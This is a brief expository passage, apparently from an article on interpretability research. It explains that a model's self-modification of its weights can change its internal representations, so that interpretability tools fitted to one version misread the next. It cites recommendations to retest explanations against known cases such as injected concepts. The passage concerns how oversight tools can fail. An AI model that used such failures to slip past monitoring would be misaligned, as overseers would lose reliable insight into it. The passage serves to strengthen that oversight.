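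Self-modification makes these tools even less reliable, because a change to a model's weights can also change how it represents things. A tool fitted to one version's activity may therefore misread the next version. Pu and colleagues recommend retesting any explanation of a model's behavior once a successor has changed the mechanism behind it. To do this, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model is representing, such as the concepts Lindsey injected into Claude, and they need new cases after each rewrite.
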